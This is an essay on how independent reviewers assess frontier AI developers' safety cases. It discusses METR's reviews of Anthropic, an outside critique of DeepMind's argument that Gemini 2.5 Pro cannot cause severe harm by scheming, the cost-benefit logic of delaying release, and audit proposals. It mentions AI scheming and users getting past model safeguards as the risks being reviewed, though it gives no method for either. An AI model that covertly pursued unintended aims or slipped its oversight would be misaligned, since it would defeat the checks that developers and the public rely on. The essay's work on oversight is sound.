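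The reviewers found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. Of the redacted material, only the details of how the models differed from one another mattered to their judgment. Anthropic also took their advice to add a description of what it had shared privately. METR examined five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. It thought that one, labeled as protecting public safety, also protected the company's operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside.

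Readers can't judge redacted text, so it helps to have an outsider confirm that it contains nothing alarming. Anthropic later adopted this practice more generally, promising in its risk report on Mythos Preview to show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

Anthropic also had power over the reviews' publication. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR had to submit its pilot review to Anthropic before publishing it. They had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential information, and the company made no changes. Anthropic could veto publication of the March and May 2026 reviews. METR rephrased its description of one minor issue in the March review to reveal less about how the company had trained the model, and it reported no redactions in the May review.

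A company might suppress only its worst reviews, and readers could not tell from the published reviews alone. This risk was somewhat lower in both cases because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if a review had never appeared.

The veto still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on October 20. This relatively light review used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic's comments led to small changes in wording and method, but no redactions or changed conclusions.

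By then Anthropic had announced a different arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto, though Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

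The independent assessment of November 5 is an early example of how much a developer's power to redact can matter. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other AI developers. The reviewers responded by publishing a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

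Greater access therefore gave the reviewers a better basis for their conclusions but left readers less able to check them. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since anyone who worries that AI is progressing too fast should hesitate to publish instructions for speeding it up. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might well have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

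In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) contrasts reviews of AI risk with financial audits. An accountant can verify a company's books because the profession has agreed on what the books should contain, but AI developers make no such standardized claims about safety, and nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. If Cotra is right, a confidential review is mostly expert opinion, and standards will be hard to develop when outsiders can't see the experts' reasoning.

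### The review of DeepMind's safety case

The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case had hardly any private access, so readers can check nearly all of the team's reasoning. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Six people each worked on the review for about one day a week over three months. They had backgrounds in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had not worked on a safety case before.

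DeepMind's argument has two premises. To cause severe harm (*H*), a misaligned model would need both stealth on a level with the most skilled humans (*S*) and at least a basic awareness of its own situation (*A*). Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. In symbols:

*H* → (*S* and *A*)
not *S*, or not *A*
therefore not *H*

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to show that a premise is doubtful or that the terms are unclear, and Barrett and colleagues did both.

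Their method, Assurance 2.0, comes from safety engineering. It breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and its goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Reviewers therefore go through the case step by step and write down every defeater, or reason for doubt, they can find.

Each member first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that nobody's opinion would steer the others. The team then asked what decision the case was meant to support and exactly what system it covered. It wrote its own description of that system and its own list of ways an AI model inside Google could cause severe harm, and worked out four in detail. Two members each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters and then criticized each other's lists. Others checked whether the cited literature supported the premises and how much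 the test results proved. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case is not good enough to justify deployment.

The most basic problem was that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In other work it had described severe harm as harm serious enough to significantly damage humanity, and had left society to decide what qualifies. A reviewer can't check a claim that a model won't cause severe harm without knowing what counts, so Barrett and colleagues supplied their own definition: a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

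The scope was also unclear. DeepMind stated that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who run Search, Android and Chrome. DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether the case covered a person misusing a model that was also scheming. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research.

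They then looked for counter-examples to the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had supported it partly by claiming that people who work under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But staff at two companies had caused such harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million.

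Knight Capital's $460 million loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so that example is weaker than it looks. CrowdStrike's losses are clearly above the threshold. DeepMind could still reply that both cases were accidents, whereas its argument is about deliberate harm by a model that people are monitoring. That reply would be fair, but DeepMind would then have to narrow its claim about human employees and find evidence for the narrower claim. Barrett and colleagues found little support for the original claim beyond a short paragraph comparing AI with human employees.

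The team judged the test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the chatbot and internet groups in the pathogen trial score about the same. That might happen 90% of the time if the chatbot is harmless and 60% of the time if it is dangerous, since two days may be too short for the danger to appear. The ratio is 1.5, so someone who began with even odds should become only 60% confident that the chatbot is harmless.

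Barrett and colleagues did not assign probabilities for Gemini, because these would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's particular tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. The safety case depends on the second claim. The two people who did this work found it a useful discipline but the outputs not directly useful.

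The three counter-cases broadened the criticism. One objection was that tests of behavior cannot by themselves rule out dangerous capabilities. Another was that DeepMind had not described its human oversight in practical terms, and that AI may produce more output than people can realistically check. The last was that testing a product is never enough in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators also examine how the company works.

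DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft of the paper near the end. The paper's main text doesn't include the company's responses to individual objections, so it is hard to tell how many of them discussion would have resolved. METR's reviews suggest that it would have resolved some, since Anthropic settled several issues just by sending more information. DeepMind may have a detailed but unpublished description of its system.

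Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it. Instead, they used part of their four person-months to reconstruct things that DeepMind might already have had. A negative opinion from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board avoids this, because the department must do that work itself.

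The reviewers also set a demanding standard. They judged the case as if it supported a deployment decision, although it may have been only research, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the opposite bias among the case's authors. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop Assurance 2.0, so the paper's favorable view of that method is partly a self-assessment. The reviewers did praise DeepMind's openness, calling the case unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters, and they attributed its shortcomings to the state of the field. A vaguer document would have given them much less to criticize.

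### How independent are the reviewers?

DeepMind could not have stopped that review by withdrawing access, because the reviewers had almost none. METR, by contrast, relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, including benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days to run its own tests. METR worked under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026), so it had no fee to lose. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, but METR approved the final text.

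AI companies do help METR in kind, however. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for both its research and its evaluations. A reviewer in that position still depends on its clients' cooperation, even if it can do without their money.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many personal connections to the company, and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

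METR clearly has limited authority, since it can publish an objection but can't delay a release. The evidence on its independence is more mixed. A captured reviewer would be very unlikely to say publicly that a report's evidence was inadequate, or to point out a miscounted survey that outsiders had no way of discovering. But METR still endorsed Anthropic's conclusion each time, so its criticism did the company little harm. Friendship may have less effect on whether reviewers report a fault than on how serious they think it is, such as whether they call it significant or critical.

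Anthropic's criteria sensibly say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But someone who works at a company's desks and on its computers, with access it can presumably withdraw, depends on it operationally in at least one sense. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether the arrangement will create meaningful oversight, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science and the independence of third-party evaluation.

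Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Having several evaluators would help more if they examined the same claim and could disagree in public. If each covered a different subject, a company could replace a strict evaluator and nobody could point out what had changed.

Who can request a review also matters. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, was allowed to request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. A review requested by the trust would have come closest to one that the company's managers did not arrange themselves.

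### A small sample of willing developers

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about risk in the pilot review, the Opus 4.6 review and the May review. Three agreements are very little evidence about how often a reviewer would reject a developer's conclusion. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board fails 38% of impact assessments on first submission. If METR rejected developers' conclusions at that rate, it would still agree three times in a row about 24% of the time (0.62³). The three cases were also not independent of each other, because the same organization reviewed the same company each time and two of the reviews dealt with the same model.

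The developers were also unusually willing to be reviewed. Anthropic invited criticism and released it, and DeepMind published an argument detailed enough for outsiders to critique. A company with a weaker argument has good reason to do neither. Nobody can review a safety case that a developer has not written or won't share, though reviewers can sometimes test a model without its developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement, but describes METR's work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships.

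A small sample of reviews is better evidence of what reviewers can find than of how often they find it. One example is enough to show that a small outside team, working part-time from public documents, can discover that a safety case never defines the harm it rules out, or that a reviewer's questions can lead a company to correct what it believes about its own training. Nobody knows how often reviewers miss such problems, because nobody has given them a document with known errors and counted how many they found.

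In all four reviews, the models were already in use, and the reviewers never told a company that the risk was too high. Anthropic rewrote passages, corrected numbers and accepted public criticism, all of which it could do without giving up revenue. Its behavior so far is therefore a poor guide to how it, or a less cooperative developer, would respond in the hardest case, when a reviewer finds a critical issue a week before launch.

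## How a third-party board should review safety cases

A reviewer who finds a critical issue a week before launch needs rules that the company accepted before anyone knew the review's result. Government review is the best source of such rules because it has the longest record. But AI developers differ from ministries, so some lessons apply more strongly to them and others less.

### How far the comparison holds

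People who want a particular decision should not control the analysis of it, and this lesson from regulatory review applies almost unchanged to AI safety cases. Shapiro (2020), in *OIRA's Dual Role and the Future of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, draws partly on his years on OIRA's staff and argues that politics tends to win when it conflicts with the analysis. He repeats a colleague's story about a political official who wanted to hear what the analysis recommended "before I sell you down the river". Shapiro suggests that Congress, the courts or another part of the executive could check cost-benefit analyses instead. The Centre for European Reform's *Better Regulation in Europe* (2024) similarly argues that the RSB would be more effective with more institutional independence. In an AI company the competing pressure is mostly revenue rather than politics, but the remedy is still to make reviewers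 independent.

OIRA, the RSB and the RPC check public bodies, which can't hire a different reviewer or move abroad, and most of what those bodies write about a rule eventually becomes public. An AI developer may be paying its reviewer, can refuse to share information and has secrets it may reasonably protect. The evidence on capture therefore applies more strongly to an AI board. The European Ombudsman thought RSB members should avoid meeting individual lobbyists, although those lobbyists weren't paying for the reviews.

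Private warnings may work less well on companies than on government departments. At least 85% of the British assessments that received an informal warning later passed, but departments knew that a red rating would become public. A company would probably respond as well as the departments did only if it also expected a published verdict.

The two fields also differ in method. Analysts broadly agree on what an impact analysis should contain, including the baseline and the treatment of uncertainty, but safety cases have no such standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure, and finds little agreement on the key risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework relies on audit methods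 that do not yet exist. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

When there is no agreed method, a developer can fail a review for reasons that have little to do with safety. Barrett and colleagues counted DeepMind's either-or argument as a breach of the format they applied, although the argument is logically valid. Scores and pass rates will therefore mean less for safety cases than for impact analyses. A completeness check is still useful, and comparing reviewers' separate marks matters even more, since even with shared criteria the Mercatus graders gave identical marks in only 39% of pairs. The board should publish its own standard and apply any change only to later submissions.

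Delay has different effects in the two fields. While OIRA held a proposed rule on silica dust for over two and a half years, workers went on breathing the dust. Delaying a dangerous model may prevent harm, though it also keeps people from whatever the model does well, so a long review of a safety case is not necessarily a failure. The advice to measure delay and publish the age of pending cases still applies. The lobbying will differ, because companies facing a costly rule often gain from delay, whereas a developer wants quick approval and its rivals may want a slow review.

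Finally, a rule stays the same until somebody amends it, while a developer may change its model every week. A safety case may rely on a model lacking certain abilities, and Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are actively trying to improve many of these. They want each case to specify what observed behavior would invalidate it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further, proposing that an audit finding should automatically lapse when one of its main assumptions no longer holds. Regulatory review is a poor guide here because reviewers usually return to a rule only after years.

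### When review before release is worth the delay

Review before release is worth its delay if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its costs:

*p·d·L* > *c·t* + (1 − *p*)·*f·B*

- *p* is the chance that the safety case is unsound.
- *d* is the chance that review catches an unsound case.
- *L* is the harm avoided when it does.
- *c* is the cost of each day of delay, and *t* is the number of days.
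- *f* is the chance that the board wrongly blocks a sound case.
- *B* is the benefit lost when it does.

Suppose *p* is 0.3, *d* is 0.5, *L* is 100, *c* is 0.2, *f* is 0.05 and *B* is 20. These numbers are invented, and *L*, *c* and *B* could be in any unit of money. The expected harm avoided is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. Wrongly blocking sound cases costs 0.7 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.7 on average. The remaining 14.3 would cover about 71 days of delay at 0.2 a day.

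A model can be safe even if its safety case is unsound. METR found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate but still thought the risk was very low. *L* is therefore an average over many harmless models and a few dangerous ones. If one unsound case in a hundred is for a model that would do 10,000 units of damage, and the other 99 models would do none, *L* is 100. The board should also subtract the benefits people lose while the company repairs its case.

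The table shows how the break-even point moves when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| None | 71 days |
| Harm avoided falls from 100 to 10 | 4 days |
| Harm avoided rises from 100 to 1,000 | 746 days |
| Chance of an unsound case falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 20 days |
| Chance of catching it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 34 days |
| Daily cost rises from 0.2 to 1 | 14 days |
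| Chance of a wrongful block rises from 0.05 to 0.2 | 61 days |

Nobody knows the harm to within a factor of ten, so the formula can't determine how long a review should take, but it helps show where people disagree. A developer who calls a one-month review wasteful and a critic who would accept two years may agree about everything except *L*. Wrongful blocks matter fairly little with these numbers, though developers may well complain about them most.

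The best length for a review is shorter than the break-even point of 71 days, because by then the delay has used up the whole benefit. Reviewers usually find the obvious faults early, so each extra week should catch less, much as the gains in Ellig and Fike's scores flatten out after two or three months. Suppose ten more days would raise the chance of catching an unsound case from 0.5 to 0.6. The benefit is 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3 and the loss from delay is 2, so the board should continue. If another ten days would raise the chance only to 0.63, the benefit is 0.9, which is less than the loss of 2, so the board should stop.

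Reviewing a model after release avoids the cost of delay but cannot prevent harm that happens in the meantime. Let *r* be the share of the harm that a later review could still prevent. If reviewers are equally accurate either way, review before release is better when *p·d*·(1 − *r*)·*L* > *c·t*. With an *r* of 0.6, review before release is better if it takes less than 30 days. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), a recall is impossible, so *r* is close to zero and the limit rises to 75 days.

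Reviewers may judge a model more accurately after its release than before. METR would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 without several weeks of public use to learn from. But a company has more reason to resist a finding that it should withdraw a model once customers are paying for it.

Releasing a model in stages can reduce both the benefits lost to a delayed release and the harm from releasing an unsafe model. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. They would get much of the benefit while the review continued, and the board could still stop wider release.

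### One risk report from start to finish

Suppose the chatbot's developer has trained a stronger model and writes a risk report on it. In the report's safety case, the developer claims that the model gives amateurs no meaningful help in making a pathogen. Under its own framework, the developer cannot release a model that raises amateurs' success rate in a trial by more than 10 percentage points.

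Two months before submission, the company meets the board's staff to agree in writing on which version of the model the case describes, who will use it, what counts as severe harm and what decision the case supports. Barrett and colleagues had to guess most of these details for DeepMind. The company also lists every other version in use, including those without filters. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor approves the safest product and never sees a riskier one. Only the team testing the model may use it until the board gives its verdict.

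The company then registers its plan for the trial, so it can't change the measure of success after seeing the results. The board's staff warn that two days may be too short, but they don't design a better trial, because they would later be judging their own work. The company can buy design help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessors can provide extra expertise and capacity for a developer's own assessments.

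On day 0 the company submits the report, the unredacted evidence and the original test logs. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late if no records were made at the time. A summary written afterwards may leave out failed runs that nobody thought important. A named executive signs a list of the relevant tests the company ran but did not use. The board has five working days to return the file as incomplete, which would take both sides much less work than a full review that ends with a request for the missing material.

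The file is complete, so the verdict is due on day 30. Four reviewers work on the case full-time. They write their own list of dangers before reading the company's, then note where the two differ. Each then reads the case alone and records every defeater they find. They divide the argument between them, criticize one another's lists of defeaters and only then meet the company. The board also pays an outside critic to do the same work separately.

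One reviewer notices that the trial was very small. Of the 40 volunteers with the chatbot, six completed the stand-in task, compared with five of the 40 who had only the internet. The company calls this 2.5-point difference negligible. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -13 to +18 points. The trial therefore can't rule out a rise well above the company's limit of 10 points. The volunteers also had only two days, so the result is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could do.

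Another reviewer suspects that the company tested an older version of the model. The company sends records showing that it tested the same version it plans to release, and the board checks them and closes that defeater. The board hires a specialist firm to attack the filters. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck distinguishes producing facts from analyzing evidence and, because the skills are so different, doubts that one organization needs to do both. That division suits a small board, which can't employ a specialist for every danger.

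The company receives the draft opinion on day 24 and has three days to correct factual errors. It can also dispute the reasoning, but the board publishes that reply alongside the opinion rather than negotiating the wording. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar record of a company's objections and the auditor's answers.

On day 30 the board rates the case "not supported". The other possible verdicts are "supported" and "supported for a narrower claim". The reviewers also give their own estimate of the danger. They think the model probably adds little risk, but that nobody has shown this. Keeping the two judgments separate preserves the most useful feature of METR's review of the automated research section.

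Making two judgments also helps with a problem that Buck describes. If assessors mark a company down for withholding information, their ratings may look wrong to people who know more. The rating site AI Lab Watch lost credibility with some Google DeepMind staff because it gave Google a poor score for security that Google had not disclosed. But if assessors just make their best guess, a company can benefit from hiding bad information. With two judgments, a company that withholds evidence loses its favorable verdict, and reviewers don't have to exaggerate the risk.

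The company would need about 160 volunteers in each group to bring the top of that interval down to 10 points if success rates stayed the same. It doesn't want to wait for a larger trial, so it blocks all laboratory instructions and limits the safety claim to that restricted version. It resubmits on day 44 with new tests of the block. Two reviewers take 14 days to check the revision. One of them hasn't seen the first version or its verdict, which guards against reluctance to fail the same company twice.

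On day 58 the board rates the narrower claim "supported". The verdict lasts six months, or until the company changes the model, the filters or the tools the model can use. With the invented numbers above, the loss from the delay is 11.6 against a possible 14.3, so the review was worth holding, though not by much.

When the company releases the model, the board publishes both opinions, the dates, the contact log, and a table of defeaters with the company's answer to each. It marks every redaction and says which conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't see. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to disclose, at a minimum, that such evidence exists and what role it plays in the argument. If the company had abandoned the model, the board would still include the failed submission in its yearly count.

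A month later there is a disease outbreak, and vaccine laboratories ask for the version with laboratory instructions. The board's opinion on that version is still "not supported". The official who controls releases decides the need is urgent and gives 300 vetted laboratories access for 90 days. She signs a statement of her reasons, and the board publishes it with its opinion on the same day. By contrast, the public waited more than five weeks to learn that the Future Homes Standard had been rated red. The override does not change the board's verdict, and the board counts it separately.

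Before release, the company predicted that users would get past the new block fewer than 20 times in three months. They get past it 65 times, so the board suspends its verdict, and the company has to repair the block or make a new argument. The reviewers also recorded beforehand how likely they thought the company's prediction was to come true. After a few years of such forecasts, outsiders could see whether the reviewers' confidence deserved trust.

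The board should also test its own reviewers. Once a year, it could give a team a realistic case with ten planted errors, without telling them which case it was. If they found six, the board would have a rough first estimate of 0.6 for *d*, the chance of catching a fault. Without such a test, it would have to guess.

### How many reviewers?

One round of reviewing DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. At that rate, 20 reports a year would take 80 person-months, or about seven reviewers handling about three reports each. OIRA once had 22 people for about 600 rules, or 27 each, which may explain why some of its reviews were brief.

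Seven reviewers are probably too few. If eight of the 20 cases failed at first and each second round took one person-month, the total would be 88 person-months. Reviewers also need holidays and time to learn about new models, so if each had ten months a year for reviews, the board would need nine. Another lawyer, an editor and someone to run the contact log would bring the staff to at least 12.

The four person-months are also an uncertain guide to how long a board's reviews would take. A board could save time by demanding information that Barrett and colleagues had to reconstruct, but it would also have to read confidential logs and interview staff, so its reviews could easily take longer.

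Companies tend to release models in response to one another, so submissions will come in bursts. If each case had a team of four, three cases in one month would need 12 reviewers. With nine reviewers, the board could handle two cases, and the third would wait. A 30-day wait would use up 6 of the 14.3 units that the review could justify losing to delay. The board should therefore keep a list of vetted part-time reviewers. Academics are a likely source, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and professors for audits.

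They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that a deeper one lasting several months costs $1 million or more. At those prices, twenty limited audits a year would cost $6 million to $12 million, and twenty deeper ones would cost at least $20 million. For comparison, Sexton puts the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, at $15 million and wants it raised to at least $100 million.

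A review board may find it easier to raise money than to hire qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organizations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists skills, quality and access to information among the main problems of its wider AI assurance market. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues also expect California to need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

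### Current proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed proposal so far. It describes four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor can see and therefore rule out.

| Level | Time and access | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; outside access to the model and some private documents | No glaring faults, if the company's statements are true |
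| 2, moderate | Months; safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | The company followed its policies in the areas sampled |
| 3, high | Several years; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and any large undisclosed training run |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even by a determined company |

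Brundage and colleagues count METR's pilot review among the first audits at level 1. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The labels would help readers a good deal, because "an auditor approved it" can describe anything from three weeks of testing to years of inspection. The proposal would increase demand for auditing by organizations that employ several of its contributors, but it also calls for strict rules on those organizations.

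A board reviewing safety cases would need about level 2 access. With only level 1 access, the board would have to trust the company's account of which tests it ran. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Such an examination would reveal dangers that a single safety case leaves out, but would take more than 30 days. The board could examine each company this way once a year and use the results when it reviews individual models.

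The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal system. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance* (2026) lists it as bill 9925, introduced on July 23, 2026 and under deliberation. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Developers above a certain size would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization".

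These organizations would go well beyond checking compliance and judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. They would cover models that a company uses only internally, report at least every six months and describe any limits on their access. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, which improves on Anthropic's power to veto METR's early reviews. In Illinois, by contrast, no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report (DLA Piper, 2026).

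The bill's definition of adequate safeguards is less convincing. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who found a serious danger would have to estimate how much the model might contribute to medicine or economic growth. Safety reviewers have no special knowledge of these benefits, and the developer can supply very optimistic forecasts. The definition would also give verifiers the same conflict between analysis and policy that OIRA has.

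The bill would also require the government to revoke a verifier's license if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This would discourage automatic approval, but it would also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable fault so they could later say they had warned the developer. Ranking faults by whether they would change the conclusion, as METR does, would make such padding easier to spot.

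### One board or several auditors?

Brundage and colleagues favor a broad pool of private auditors. Several auditors would bring more kinds of expertise, try different methods and avoid a single point of failure. This argument is strong while nobody knows which methods work. Even a careful reviewer misses things, as METR did when it repeated Anthropic's miscounted survey in one review and found the error in the next. Private organizations can also pay more than a government and hire faster. A president would also find it harder to pressure five auditors than one agency.

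The usual danger is that companies will hire whichever auditor is easiest to satisfy. Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both forbid audit fees that depend on the result but let developers choose their auditors. Sexton warns that verifiers could become rubber stamps because the developers pay them. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and want research into other ways to pay auditors, such as through insurers, levies or a fund run by a regulator.

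The small number of frontier developers makes auditors more financially dependent on each one. In other fields, auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. An auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each. It could take other clients, but it would then have less time to specialize in frontier AI.

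If a single board reviews every safety case, companies can't take their business to another reviewer, and the board can compare them by the same standard, as the RPC does with departments. But the board's members could all miss the same kind of problem for years.

The best arrangement is probably for the board to license several review teams and assign one to each case. The board would pay the team from the levy on developers and publish its opinion under a common standard. Teams would compete on quality, which the board would judge by whether they caught deliberately planted errors and whether later events supported their opinions. A developer could object to a team because of a conflict of interest but could not choose the replacement.

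For every fifth case, the board should assign two teams that don't communicate until both have finished. With 20 reports a year, this means four extra reviews, or 16 person-months. Comparing the teams' verdicts would show how often a verdict depends on who reviews the case. Brundage and colleagues propose agreement between auditors as one measure of quality, and having a second auditor repeat an audit as a way to check the first auditor's work. If the teams often disagreed, the board would have good reason to express its verdicts less confidently.

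Somebody also has to check the board. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the body Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee American accounting firms. If a board assigns the work, a legislature's audit office could do the same job by inspecting a few files a year. The office should have no part in promoting AI or deciding on releases.

### Veto or advice?

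Sexton argues for a veto that would stop the release of any model that failed its review. Governments check medicines and nuclear technology before the public is exposed to them. He points out that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model, though the Foundation for American Innovation reports that the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Reports every six months could easily miss a model that a company trains and releases between them.

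Sexton also argues that the US government already has a veto but no proper procedure for using it. If so, abolishing formal vetoes would not stop the government from blocking access to models for political reasons. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

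The British experience is also a reason not to rely on advice alone. The red rating of the Employment Rights Bill seems to have improved the analysis without affecting the decision.

A board with an absolute veto would have to judge safety cases correctly more often than current methods allow. It would also attract more lobbying. Reviewers might hesitate to reject a safety case if a single rejection ended a product, and might delay the case instead, as OIRA did with some rules.

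The formula allows a rough comparison between advice and a veto. Suppose a decision-maker ignores half of the board's negative verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. The effective chance of stopping an unsound case falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of wrongly stopping a sound one falls from 0.05 to 0.025. Review then justifies only about 36 days of delay instead of 71, so the 58-day review of the chatbot would have taken too long. If the decision-maker could overrule only the mistaken verdicts, review would justify 75 days. Advice is therefore better than a veto only if the person receiving it has good judgment and an incentive to use it, and a chief executive facing a rival's launch is unlikely to have both.

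A temporary hold is a reasonable compromise. A negative opinion from the board would stop the release for 30 days, during which the company could revise its case. An official outside the company could end the hold early or extend it for another 30 days, but would have to publish the reasons either way and could not edit the board's opinion. If the official did nothing, the hold would expire and the board would publish its opinion that day.

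This resembles the RSB's old power to hold up a proposal, and it avoids OIRA's ability to block a proposal by never finishing its review. It favors release when an official is too timid to act, which would be hard to defend if the company plans to publish the model's weights. In that case the hold should last until somebody decides, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

It also matters which official holds the emergency power. The FRONTIER Act gives it to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also promotes American business. A safety regulator would have less reason to favor a quick release, though it might give too little weight to the benefits of a new model. Whoever holds the power, the law should let the company and outside groups challenge the decision in court, so that a judge can compare the official's reasons with the board's opinion.

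Until a law creates such an official, a board could operate by agreement. Developers would sign contracts that commit them to the 30-day hold, give them no veto over what the board publishes and require the chief executive to sign any override. A company could still leave when its contract ended, so the contract should last several years and require six months' public notice of withdrawal. This would prevent a company from quitting as soon as its model failed.
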